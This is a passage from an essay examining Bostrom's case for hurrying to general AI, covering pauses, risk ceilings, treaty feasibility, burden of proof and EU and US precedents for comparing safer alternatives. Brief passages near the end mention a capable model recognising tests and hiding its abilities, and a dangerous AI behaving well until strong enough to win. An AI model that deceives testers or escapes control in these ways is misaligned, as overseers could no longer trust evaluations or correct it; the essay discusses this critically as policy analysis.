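Bostrom also considers a pause with no fixed length. Researchers test the system repeatedly, launch early if it keeps passing, and continue working if it fails. This is better than choosing a date in advance, but the tests he imagines can usually identify a terrible system but can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a bad result.

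Another weakness of the advice to hurry first is that it relies on these models, in which all of the danger comes at launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) spreads the danger over the whole of development. It treats each AI model a company runs as dangerous for as long as it is in use, and each step to a stronger model as dangerous in itself. In its main scenario, a company at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can do all programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance of losing control along the way. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so people who pause only at the end have already run most of the risk.

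Gan asks whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly danger under a fixed ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival could not catch up. In the scenario, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, so the research would take at least about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

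One plan that can keep them is for the company to do only safety research for a year, then follow its original schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after that year the company needs only an eighth of its computers to make progress that would have taken half of them before, and the rest can keep working on safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 8 per cent, even if safety research is only about 69 per cent as productive as assumed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

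The 75 per cent and the assumed productivity come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan points out that estimates of the risk from other forecasters and surveys range from 5 to 25 per cent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, but the model is a good reason to find out before relying on a short pause at the end.

### If people stopped ageing without general AI

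The case for haste in Bostrom's paper is that people die while they wait for AI. He accepts that much of this case would disappear if death rates fell far enough. With the anti-ageing breakthrough he imagines, waiting 50 years would put people's lives at no more risk than waiting under ten years does today.

He also calculates the best pause if medicine had already brought the death rate down to the level he expects superintelligence to achieve by the time general AI first exists. In the scenario with the burst of safety progress, the best pause for a system that starts with a 50 per cent chance of killing everybody rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people also discount the future by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3, it rises to nearly 15 years. For a system that starts with an 80 per cent chance, the three corresponding pauses are 6.3, 18 and 34 years.

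A less dramatic treatment could also change when to launch. In the invented example at the start, suppose that ordinary medicine cut each person's yearly chance of dying from 2.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. People should then wait about seven years, until the AI risk is below 5 per cent, instead of launching today.

This concession means that general AI is urgent, even for people now alive, only if nothing else will slow ageing soon. One reader complained in the online discussion of the paper that Bostrom modelled eight scenarios for progress in AI safety but never estimated the chance of an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because the paper's main results assume there will be no such breakthrough. Bostrom does give reasons to doubt one. He says that progress on ageing has been slow, and that new medicines need long trials and then more time to reach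 most of the world.

In the same discussion, Bostrom agreed that better medicine for ageing would be a good way to make a later launch the best option for existing people. If people could become safe individually and collectively, he wrote, their own interests would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI. So even someone who accepts his whole framework has a reason to fund research on ageing, vaccines and arms control first.

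### Killing 97 per cent of people

Bostrom's first model treats a gamble with everybody's life like the certain death of some. One reader worked out what this implies when the chance of everyone dying is 97 per cent. The model justifies launching AI at that risk, and it equally justifies killing 97 people in every hundred, chosen at random, to give the other three 1,400 years each. Most people would find that trade monstrous. But if we care about the future at all, the gamble is worse, because survivors of the killings could have children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody.

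Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level, and his later models include some of the factors it omits. He also argued that the killings would leave people with wildly unequal lives, whereas the gamble would affect everyone equally. He added that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the numbers are the same.

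The first reply is fair, but the later models still accept risks of around 20 per cent, and the reader's objection applies equally at 20 per cent and at 97. The second reply is a problem for the models, because if killing people is worse than letting them die, a death caused by AI should count for more than a death from old age, and Bostrom's calculations count them equally. In the invented example with *h* at 2.5 per cent, any weight above two makes waiting better than launching today. At the five-to-one ratio that McMahan stipulated for bystanders in war, people should wait about nine years, until the AI risk is 4 per cent. The right weight may well be lower than five, since most of the people at risk also stand to gain, but it is hard to see why the two kinds of death should count equally.

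### Future generations and what people want

Bostrom says openly that his models count only people who already exist. In these models, everyone dying at once is therefore no worse than the same people dying separately at the same ages, with children and grandchildren living on after them.

The reader who raised the objection about killing 97 per cent of people also reprogrammed the life-expectancy model, and found one wrong entry in Bostrom's table. He then asked how the launch dates would change if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best launch date for existing people is in eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, and the AI risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to about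 6. With the same one-tenth sacrifice, every case in the table where Bostrom had recommended an immediate launch became a delay of at least four years. The method is crude, since nobody knows what sacrifice people would really make, but the recommendation is not robust if giving up a tenth of a very long life changes it this much.

People who are alive now also care about more than their own health and lifespan. Jan Kulveit objected that they want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom answered that concern for one's family is also a reason against delay, because people have parents who cannot wait. His answer covers living relatives but not unborn grandchildren or the wish that humanity should continue, which he left for a separate analysis of existential risk.

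The main dispute in the discussion was over how strong that wish is. Bostrom argued that governments behave much more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible future people. He said they spend less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for the living, and leave large debts behind. Another commenter mentioned falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked plainly. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. I think the critic is right that the model depends on indifference. It gives future people no weight, while the evidence shows at most that most people give them a small weight. The reader's calculation suggests that even a small weight is enough to make a difference.

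Häggström thinks the restriction to existing people lets Bostrom deny responsibility for the paper's conclusions. On his account, anyone upset by them can be told that they merely follow from one perspective, while politicians and AI companies may take them as advice. Bostrom says that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, and that it is useful to work out what one part of a more complicated morality implies. That is normal practice in philosophy. But the paper also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence, and a hurried reader could easily miss how much the comparison assumes.

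### How a pause could raise the risk

So far, waiting has changed nothing except the date. A real pause would have other effects, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which it could go wrong. Most of them alter one of the quantities in the timing rule:

| What could go wrong | Effect |
|---|---|
| People go on misusing the AI that already exists, or countries threaten each other over suspected cheating | *h* rises |
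| Development moves to secret, military or less careful projects | *s* falls |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | *a* jumps |
| A pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people unwilling to pause again | No pause when research is most productive |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | The launch never happens |

Such effects could greatly shorten the best delay. In the invented example, if a badly run pause raised the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and halved the rate of safety progress to 5 per cent, the best delay would fall from 23 years to about two. Biodefence and arms control lengthen the best delay, which would grow to about 30 years if they halved the original risk to 0.05 per cent a year.

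The dangers of pausing also depend on who pauses. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead for extra safety work, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts present leads at a few months at most. A government ban could last longer, and might exempt the armed forces. An international ban could cover them too, but it would be the hardest to lift and would need strict enforcement, which he fears could become oppressive. Governments also might not agree to one.

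A permanent ban would be a loss if general AI could one day be made safe. Delay could become permanent if people kept finding what seemed like good reasons to postpone the launch. Over the next century, though, the loss would be smaller than it sounds. If other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a hundred years without general AI, the same as its chance of surviving a launch today.

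## Does a safer alternative count if governments are unlikely to adopt it?

Even an effective treaty protects no one if governments never sign it. Defenders of general AI can use this to dismiss a ban or a long delay and argue that AI is the best protection humanity will actually get. Whether this is fair depends on who is deciding and why governments are unlikely to sign.

### Who is deciding

| Who decides | Could it bring about a worldwide ban on superintelligence? | What else could it do? |
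|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Yes, if enough governments agreed | Anything people can do together |
| One government | Only with other governments | Propose a treaty, restrict companies at home, pay for research on inspections |
| One AI company | No | Stop, build something safer, campaign for a treaty, promise to stop if its rivals do |

General AI may be unnecessary for humanity even if building it is the safest option open to one company. The company may be right that it had no better choice, but the governments that let it go ahead may still have had one.

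In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith imagines a vineyard where the grapes will soon go bad. One picker can't save the harvest however hard she works, but a fruit-pickers' union can, because it can make decisions as a group and coordinate its members. A crowd of workers who cannot reach a joint decision does not count as an agent that could pick the grapes, even if it has enough people to do the work.

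Humanity is more like the crowd than the union, since no institution can decide for everyone. But Lawford-Smith also points out that what people can do later depends on what they do now. For example, she can't speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class to learn it. Similarly, governments that could not enforce a ban this year could set up the inspections that would let them enforce one in five years.

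An AI company can at least ask governments for a treaty, just as Eggert's country A can ask others to act.

### Unlikely or infeasible?

People often call a plan infeasible when they only mean that it won't happen. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, treats this as a mistake. For example, Australia almost certainly won't invade Tuvalu, a tiny Pacific country, even though it could.

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that something is feasible if we could bring it about. They judge this by how likely the people concerned would be to succeed if they tried. According to *Feasibility* (2016), they use one test for whether something is feasible at all and another for how feasible it is. Lawford-Smith thinks the second is more useful in politics, where we usually want to rank options rather than rule them out.

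Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the American and Chinese governments will seriously try to ban superintelligence, and an 80 per cent chance that they would succeed if they did. The chance of getting a ban this way is only 8 per cent, mainly because the governments are unlikely to try. On this account, a ban is still quite feasible, because a serious attempt would probably succeed.

One objection is that some people can't try. Southwood's *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* describes Alarice, a concert pianist who cannot bring herself to play Chopsticks because she associates it with something terrible from her childhood. She would play it easily if she tried, but she is psychologically incapable of trying, so Southwood denies that playing it is feasible for her.

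On Southwood's own account, an action is feasible if it is a fitting thing to deliberate about, meaning the agent could settle whether it happens by deciding. This excludes flukes, such as hitting the bullseye 100 times in a row while blindfolded. It also excludes what the agent cannot bring herself to choose, but not what she merely doesn't want to do. In his example, a reader is almost certain never to open the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, because a friend has warned him that they are insufferably dull, but he could still decide to read them, so reading them is feasible.

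Are presidents more like Alarice or more like the reluctant reader? Southwood would call a treaty infeasible if the two governments could never agree, whatever happened, but he adds that many disagreements may only look intractable. He also discusses the philosopher Zofia Stemplowska's test of whether people would try if somebody raised the stakes. The reader would presumably get through Robbe-Grillet if somebody threatened to burn his house down. Southwood doubts that this test can explain what feasibility is, but it is useful for telling whether people are unwilling or unable to do something. If a frightening accident would make Washington and Beijing negotiate about AI, they are able to negotiate.

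Southwood also warns that people may call a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when it is only infeasible without higher petrol prices. Similarly, nobody could ban superintelligence without costing AI investors any money, but it doesn't follow that nobody could ban it. Mistakes like this tend to last because people stop thinking about an option once they have ruled it out.

### Professor Procrastinate

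A harder problem is what to do about an option that somebody could take but won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the standard example. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on the paper she will present when she applies for jobs:

- If he agrees and writes the comments, she will get a first-rate job offer.
- If he declines, she will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate offer.
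- If he agrees and doesn't write them, she will get no offer.

He is perfectly able to write the comments. But if he agrees, he won't.

Philosophers called actualists think he should decline, because what he ought to do depends partly on what he would actually do next. Possibilists think he should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to him.

Both views have ugly consequences. If the student's life depended on the comments, possibilists would still have to say that he should agree, even though he would then let her die. Actualists seem to excuse people for being lazy or wicked. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualists must tell him to kill the one, even though he could kill nobody.

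Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has two kinds of obligation. He ought to agree and write the comments, but given that he won't write them, he ought to decline, and a friend who knows him well should advise him to. This seems the most sensible answer. Declining may be the best he will manage, but he is still at fault for not doing better.

It also matters who is relying on the prediction. Southwood suggests that a journal editor may reasonably decide not to send Procrastinate a paper because he won't finish the review in time. The editor has to plan around Procrastinate's laziness. But Procrastinate can't as easily justify declining the review for the same reason, even if he is right about himself, because he could stop being lazy.

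If an option really is no longer available, whoever destroyed it may still be to blame, like the governments whose neglect made coercion necessary. In another of Southwood's examples, a borrower deliberately burns a friend's first edition of Newton's *Principia*. He can no longer return the book, but the friend can still hold him to account.

### A company that calls regulation hopeless

Suppose an AI company says it has to build general AI because governments will never regulate the industry properly, while its lobbyists try to defeat a bill that would require a licence for the most dangerous systems. The bill has a 10 per cent chance of passing, but would have a 40 per cent chance if the company stopped lobbying against it.

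A foreign government planning its own defences should use the 10 per cent figure, because it is in the editor's position. The company should use a figure of at least 40 per cent, because it could stop its lobbying at any time. Otherwise it could make general AI "necessary" by spending enough money to oppose the alternatives.

The company might answer that many others are lobbying too, and that the chance of regulation would rise only from 10 to 11 per cent if it stopped. That is a fair answer for one company, but not for the industry as a whole. A company may also oppose a bill without opposing regulation, because it thinks the bill is badly written and is campaigning for a better one. But then it evidently doesn't believe that regulation is hopeless.

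A company that campaigned honestly for a treaty and lost would have a much better case for building general AI. It would still have to show that people would be safer if it continued than if it stopped.

Companies can also guard against their own future failings, just as Professor Procrastinate could give a colleague £500 to keep if he misses the deadline. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that a person's later failings affect what he ought to do now only if he can't now control them. By that standard, if a company can act now to prevent competition from making it careless, it can't use that future carelessness as an excuse. For example, it could give outside inspectors the power to stop a launch, or support a law that also binds its rivals.

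### Judging treaties and launches by the same standard

It is easy to make an unfair comparison between a realistic treaty, with cheating and delays, and an ideal launch of general AI, in which researchers take all the time they need and the company stops if a test goes badly. The ideal launch also depends on people behaving better than they may in practice.

Some invented figures show what goes wrong. They give humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years:

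| Plan | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| A treaty that governments adopt and keep | 97% |
| A careful launch of general AI | 95% |
| A hasty launch | 80% |
| A launch that is equally likely to be careful or hasty | 87.5% |
| An attempt at a treaty with a 20% chance of success, followed by the same uncertain launch if it fails | 89.4% |

The treaty is better than general AI whether we assume that both plans go perfectly (97 per cent against 95) or allow for political failure in both (89.4 per cent against 87.5). General AI comes out ahead, by 95 per cent to 89.4, only if we allow for political failure for the treaty but not for the launch.

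The example also shows why a low chance of success is a poor reason not to try for a treaty. If the attempt fails, people can usually fall back on what they would have done anyway. In the example, trying would be a mistake only if failure lowered the chance of survival by more than about 2.4 percentage points, perhaps by using up time that safety researchers needed.

Bostrom's advice to hurry to general AI and then pause before putting it to full use has the same structure as Procrastinate's choice. Hurrying and then pausing may be the best course, hurrying without pausing may be the worst, and not building the AI may fall somewhere in between. Anyone who opposes a moratorium because governments would abandon it should also ask whether companies would abandon the pause. If we judge companies by what they *could* do, we have to judge governments that way too.

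A defender of AI can reasonably reply that a careful launch needs less cooperation than a treaty between rival governments, because one responsible company with a good lead might manage it alone. This is a real advantage if the lead is long, but present leads are short, as Bostrom accepts. A responsible launch by one company also doesn't prevent a reckless one by another unless the first company's AI is powerful enough to stop it. Many of the obstacles to a treaty are also obstacles to a careful launch. If competition between the United States and China makes a treaty hard to get, it will also make a company reluctant to spend an extra year on tests.

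### Signs that people could limit AI

In July 2026 Ord argued that governments could ban superintelligence, and that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build it. He thought a deal to limit the use of AI in improving AI might be harder. He thinks sceptics assume the danger will always be as abstract as it is now. If AI improves gradually, leaders will see what existing systems can do, and fear for their own families and countries may persuade them where theoretical arguments have not. This is plausible, but it depends on gradual progress. Ord himself worries that if AI rapidly improved itself, society might miss the smaller failures that would otherwise warn it.

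Ord also thinks people give up on verification too soon. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted proof that the other was giving up bombers. As Ord tells it, somebody eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Two governments could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips. This would be harder to check, because chips are small and nobody knows how many have been smuggled into China. But Ord says many people who call verification impossible have spent less than a working day thinking about it, so their confidence is weak evidence that it is.

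The polling organisation AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). That is far from supporting a particular treaty or accepting the sacrifices it would require, but politicians who propose limits would not start out facing a hostile public.

People have also held back technologies before. Ord's example is human genetic enhancement. Around 1900, many intellectuals expected that everyone would breed or engineer better humans once scientists knew how. Hardly anyone does, because most researchers came to think it was wrong, and this didn't require inspectors in every laboratory. Cappelen and colleagues mention the treaty against chemical weapons, the end of airships after the *Hindenburg* caught fire, and the effect of the Three Mile Island accident, which injured nobody, on nuclear power.

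None of these cases closely resembles AI. Passengers who gave up airships could take aeroplanes, and countries that avoided nuclear power could burn coal. Few people stood to make a fortune from human cloning. By contrast, Cappelen and colleagues point out that cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and governments have banned neither cars nor the machines that pollute. People seem much more willing to give up a dangerous technology when they don't depend on it, which is a reason to limit superintelligence before anybody depends on it.

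In at least one recent case, a leading AI company held back a product despite fierce competition. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. But by November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The case doesn't show that a company would give up trying to build stronger models, which is much harder than holding back one model for its faults.

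### Reasons to expect failure

The financial pressure against a ban is enormous. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) cites Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The $3 trillion includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, but most companies with that much at stake would fight a rule that made their data centres less valuable. A ban on superintelligence alone would at least let them keep selling today's AI.

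Cappelen and colleagues add that people disagree about whether AI is an existential threat. They quote Amodei, who said in 2024 that "we don't have clear and present danger" of the kind that lets governments direct industry in wartime. Even if everyone agreed, each developer would be tempted to continue because it would keep most of the rewards of success while the rest of the world shared the risk. If it stopped, its rivals would go on creating that risk.

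Governments have also been slow with much easier rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties were not meant to stop superintelligence, but the delay shows how readily legislators give way on AI. The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude pictures of people, effective 2 December 2026. The harm from those apps was obvious and few respectable companies wanted to defend them, neither of which is true of superintelligence.

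Autonomous weapons are a more worrying precedent. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that governments had agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules. Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. If talks on superintelligence began today and went equally slowly, governments would start drafting in 2039, a year after Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to.

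He is very unsure of that date, with an 80 per cent range of about three years to more than a hundred. If such AI is two years away, a treaty that takes 13 years to begin would come too late, and only faster measures count as alternatives, such as restrictions on companies in the few countries that lead in AI. If it is twelve years away, the United States will have held three more presidential elections by then, and measures that are politically impossible now may have become possible.

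Governments could also make a less ambitious agreement than an immediate ban, by promising to halt dangerous training only if tests show that AI is close to escaping human control. They would give up little today, although they would have to agree on the tests, and a country that was ahead when it came time to halt would be tempted to dispute the results.

The evidence suggests that a worldwide ban is unlikely in the next few years, but it doesn't show that governments would fail if they tried. It also counts against developing general AI, because governments that take 13 years to start drafting rules for weapons, and postpone their own AI laws, are not well prepared to supervise the launch of a superintelligence.

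### How could a permanent ban come about?

Cappelen and colleagues set a very high standard for a ban, because they ask what would protect humanity for thousands of years. They see three ways people might adopt a ban. Public debate might convince them that AI is too dangerous, much as people came to reject slavery. AI systems might persuade people to stop, perhaps because the systems did not want to be made more powerful. Or accidents might frighten governments into acting together.

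Cappelen and colleagues give most attention to accidents that could lead to a ban. A small accident probably wouldn't be enough, whereas one that killed half of humanity surely would, but the worse an accident is, the less likely it is to happen. People would also have to see that AI had caused it, and that engineers couldn't prevent another by adjusting the system. Cappelen and colleagues therefore conclude that safety researchers who prevent every minor accident may also prevent the ban that would have saved everyone.

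Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never happen or might not be needed. They also doubt that allowing such harm would lead to a ban. A company could explain away a fatal accident as a glitch, and a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win, giving no warning.

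Sterri and Skjelbred would instead rely on unemployment to build support for a ban. If AI rapidly took over people's jobs, they argue, workers in many countries could unite to demand a ban, with support from unions and small businesses that have never cared about extinction. Slow job losses would not have the same effect, because workers might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. So they suggest that people who want a ban might at first have to speed up automation and oppose policies that would reduce the harm to workers.

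Sterri and Skjelbred admit that hastening automation to anger workers is ethically dubious, but consider it better than exploiting accidents, because we normally allow companies to replace workers with machines. But a company that buys a machine to save money isn't trying to make its former workers suffer. Campaigners who followed this plan would want workers to suffer, because the suffering would make them angry enough to act. The workers have done nothing to make themselves liable to that harm, so the plan has to pass the necessity condition too. Campaigners could instead warn workers about automation without hastening it. Sterri and Skjelbred think it would be hard to build a movement before the threat is clear. That suggests the gentler plan would be slower, but they haven't shown that it would fail.

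The harsher plan could also increase the dangers it is meant to reduce. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment could increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power, and raise the risk of nuclear war. The campaigners would need one group to speed up automation while another organised the workers against it. If the workers found out, they would be unlikely to trust either group again.

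A ban can count as an alternative to building general AI now without lasting for thousands of years, since thirty years would be long enough for a great deal of safety research and biodefence. Ord prefers an open-ended moratorium to a pause, because a pause ends automatically, while a moratorium continues until people find a compelling reason to lift it. He accepts that it could go wrong if developers gathered just below the limit, stockpiling chips and waiting to race. Governments could make that harder by also restricting the few companies that produce essential chipmaking equipment. If the moratorium lasted, investors might stop betting that it would end, leaving fewer people with a reason to fight it.

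## Who should have to show that no safer alternative exists?

If a jury can't tell whether a defendant committed a crime, it acquits him, because the prosecution has the burden of proof. Whoever has the burden of proof on general AI will also tend to lose, because the evidence settles very little. Developers can't prove that their systems will be safe, or that safer alternatives such as treaties and vaccines will fail, and their critics can't prove the opposite.

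Suppose experts agree only that a new system's chance of destroying humanity is between 1 and 20 per cent. Suppose also that, given the alternatives, building it makes sense only if the chance is below 4 per cent. The developer would not be allowed to build the system if it had to show that the risk is below 4 per cent, but would be allowed to if its critics had to show that the risk is above 4 per cent.

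### Why developers should bear the burden

Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show convincingly, before releasing a model, that the risk is small. This fits how we treat other dangerous projects. For example, people who live below a proposed dam don't have to prove that it will burst.

Developers also have most of the evidence. They have the model, the training records and the staff who built it, while outsiders see mainly what the company publishes. If critics had to prove the danger, a company could protect itself by not looking for it. Holding back a model by mistake is also reversible, because the developer can still launch it later, while extinction is permanent.

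Druzin and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, when delay could have irreversible consequences, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. This supports a government that wants to regulate AI before anyone has proved it dangerous, but in this form it doesn't require developers to prove that AI is safe. Like the right to life, the principle also covers other dangers, such as pandemics.

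### Why the burden might be too heavy

A developer might be unable to prove that its system is safe even if it is. Häggström's own criticism of safety testing supports this objection. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and people have often discovered new abilities in leading models months after their release. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers can rely on the results only if the model isn't deceiving them, which is one of the things they need to find out. If no test can show that a model is safe, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. A government should either defend a ban openly or set a standard that a safe system could meet.

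Nobody can prove that no safer alternative exists, because someone may think of one later. But a developer can show that it searched properly and explain why each plausible alternative falls short.

The more serious objection is that delay costs lives. How strong the proof must be can reflect this. Suppose that building general AI when something safer would have done adds an avoidable 5 per cent risk of extinction, or 400 million expected deaths among people now alive. Suppose also that waiting a year when nothing safer existed costs 31 million lives, the earlier figure for an AI that would prevent half of all deaths. If *p* is the chance that a safer alternative exists, building costs fewer lives on average only if:

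400*p* < 31(1 − *p*)

So *p* must be below about 7 per cent, and a developer should have to make us about 93 per cent sure that no safer alternative exists. If the mistaken delay lasted ten years, we would need to be only about 56 per cent sure. The harm done by delay is therefore a good reason for regulators to decide quickly and reconsider their refusals, but a weaker reason to make critics prove the danger, especially as these figures leave out future generations.

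### How Europe authorises dangerous chemicals

European law already makes some companies show that they have no safer alternative. Under REACH, the European Union's main regulation on chemicals, companies need permission to go on using certain very hazardous substances after a set date. An applicant goes through these steps:

1. It defines each use, such as plating metal parts, and reports on the risks to workers and the public.
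2. It submits an analysis of alternatives, covering other techniques as well as other substances, and usually an estimate of what society would lose without the substance.
3. The European Chemicals Agency publishes the uses and invites outsiders, including companies that sell alternatives, to comment.
4. One expert committee assesses the risk to health and the environment, and another assesses the economics and the alternatives.
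5. The European Commission decides. It can attach conditions, and it reviews each permission after a limited period.

A company has an easier route to authorisation if it can show that it adequately controls the risk, but this route is not available for substances with no known safe dose. Otherwise, the benefits must outweigh the risks and there must be no suitable alternative, according to Agence Europe's *Advocate General of EU Court of Justice proposes annulling partial authorisation*. These two conditions are close to the proportionality and necessity conditions.

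A company that bears this burden can still get permission. In a decision on chromium trioxide, a cancer-causing chemical used in plating, the European Commission (2024) accepted its committee's finding that refusing permission would cost society more than the harm to health. The Commission counted an alternative as suitable only if it was safer, available, and technically and economically feasible. When an alternative works for other companies but not yet for the applicant, the applicant can get permission by submitting a plan to switch. Similarly, an AI company that had only built general agents might get a year or two to change to safer designs, but its inexperience with those designs wouldn't make them unsuitable.

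The Commission has sometimes accepted weak evidence. In 2016 it let a company keep selling two lead chromate pigments for paints, including those used in road markings. According to ClientEarth's *The European Court annulled an authorisation*, many EU countries had abandoned these pigments in paint decades earlier. Sweden challenged the decision, and a court annulled it in 2019. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of 25 February 2021, Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Commission's permission required the company's customers to supply detailed proof that they needed the pigments. The Commission would hardly have needed this proof if it had already established that no alternative existed. VATupdate's *ECJ has dismissed the Commission's appeal in the lead chromate pigments case* (2021) explains that the Court of Justice rejected the appeal because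 the Commission had failed to verify that alternatives were unavailable for the various uses.

Sweden won without having to prove that a substitute would work everywhere. But the first judgment took two and a half years, and AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

An applicant can also make alternatives seem unavailable by defining the use broadly. If it treats a hundred kinds of plating as one use, no single substitute will replace chromium trioxide in all of them, even if each kind has its own substitute. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the draft Commission implementing decision partially granting an authorisation* therefore called for authorising only specifically defined uses that had no suitable alternative.

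### How American agencies compare alternatives

The United States has a weaker requirement. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before it builds or permits a project with significant effects on the environment. The agency states the project's purpose, lists feasible alternatives that would serve it, and compares their effects with each other and with the effects of doing nothing. It usually publishes a draft for comment before it decides. It doesn't have to choose the least harmful option, as long as it has properly considered the alternatives.

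An agency can avoid considering alternatives by defining a project's purpose narrowly, as a court case from Illinois shows. The city of Marion wanted to dam a creek to make a reservoir for itself and a nearby water district. The Army Corps of Engineers defined the project's purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it considered only sources large enough for both. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1997 because the Corps had never examined whether two smaller sources would do. Such a challenge would be harder to win now, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about which alternatives to study.

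A defender of general AI makes the Corps's mistake if he rejects each alternative because it can't deal with every danger by itself.

American law on job discrimination divides the burden of proof between employer and applicant. If a hiring test excludes far more women than men, the employer has to show that the business needs it. A rejected applicant can still win by proposing another test that would serve the employer as well and exclude fewer women, if the employer refuses to use it. A similar division might suit AI, because an AI company knows its own model but isn't an expert on alternatives such as respirators or missile inspections. Critics would have to name a plausible alternative and give some evidence for it. The company would then have to explain why that alternative, alone or combined with others, wasn't good enough.

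### What AI rules and company policies require

None of the main AI rules and policies of 2025 and 2026 requires a developer to compare its system with less risky ways of achieving the same goal.

| Rule or policy | What the developer has to do | Comparison with safer means? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | For the most capable models, set levels of acceptable risk, assess the model against them, and justify to regulators the decision to proceed | No |
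| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, report serious incidents | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Put sufficient safeguards in place when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability | No |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level when a model reaches a critical level of ability | No |
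| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) | Publish regular reports on risk, with reasons for continuing | Only with what other developers do |

The EU code puts some of the burden on the developer, who must argue that the risk is acceptable. But the developer sets the acceptable level itself, and it may go ahead even if a less autonomous model would do the same job at a tenth of the risk. Signing the code is voluntary, although the law behind it is binding. SB 53 forbids developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to prove that the risk is low.

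Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework, comes closest to comparing alternatives. Under earlier versions, the company promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise because the overall danger depends on several developers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's reports now cover marginal risk as well as overall risk. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to what would exist without them.

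According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic's working at the frontier. Amodei argues that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if its own models are among the best (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). That may be true, but he is comparing Anthropic's work at the frontier with leaving the frontier to its rivals, not with tool AI or a joint delay. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the new policy abandons commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

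A federal bill that Anthropic drafted would have put the burden of proof on the government. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that officials could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be hard to show even for a very dangerous system, because the government would know less about it than the company, and a danger can be serious without being imminent. Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

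### What outside reviewers found

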